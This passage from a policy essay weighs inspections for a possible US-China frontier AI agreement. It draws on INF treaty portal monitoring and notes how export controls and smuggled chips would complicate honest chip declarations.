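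American companies and security agencies would have particular reasons to keep Chinese inspectors away from frontier AI. The US government accuses Chinese companies of copying American models and would fear that an inspector might help them do it. Some data centres used for frontier AI may also serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies would not settle Chinese doubts, because the Chinese government would have to trust people working with an American company.

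Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States let Soviet inspectors live for years near a rocket plant in Utah, a very sensitive site, and check what left its gates. Americans did the same at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk. Neither side's inspectors needed to study how the permitted missiles worked. Inspectors could similarly count chips at the entrance to a data centre without seeing a model's weights or a customer's data. China and the United States would find this much easier to accept than workload records, but chip counts would not let them tell permitted work from forbidden training.

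U.S. export controls complicate even a simple count of chips. A truthful Chinese declaration would have to include any advanced chips that companies had smuggled in, which would give Washington evidence against those companies and their suppliers. It would also have to cover the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the Commerce Department restricted in November 2026. Unless the United States promised not to use the declarations to enforce its controls, Chinese companies would have good reason to hide the chips that inspectors most needed to count.
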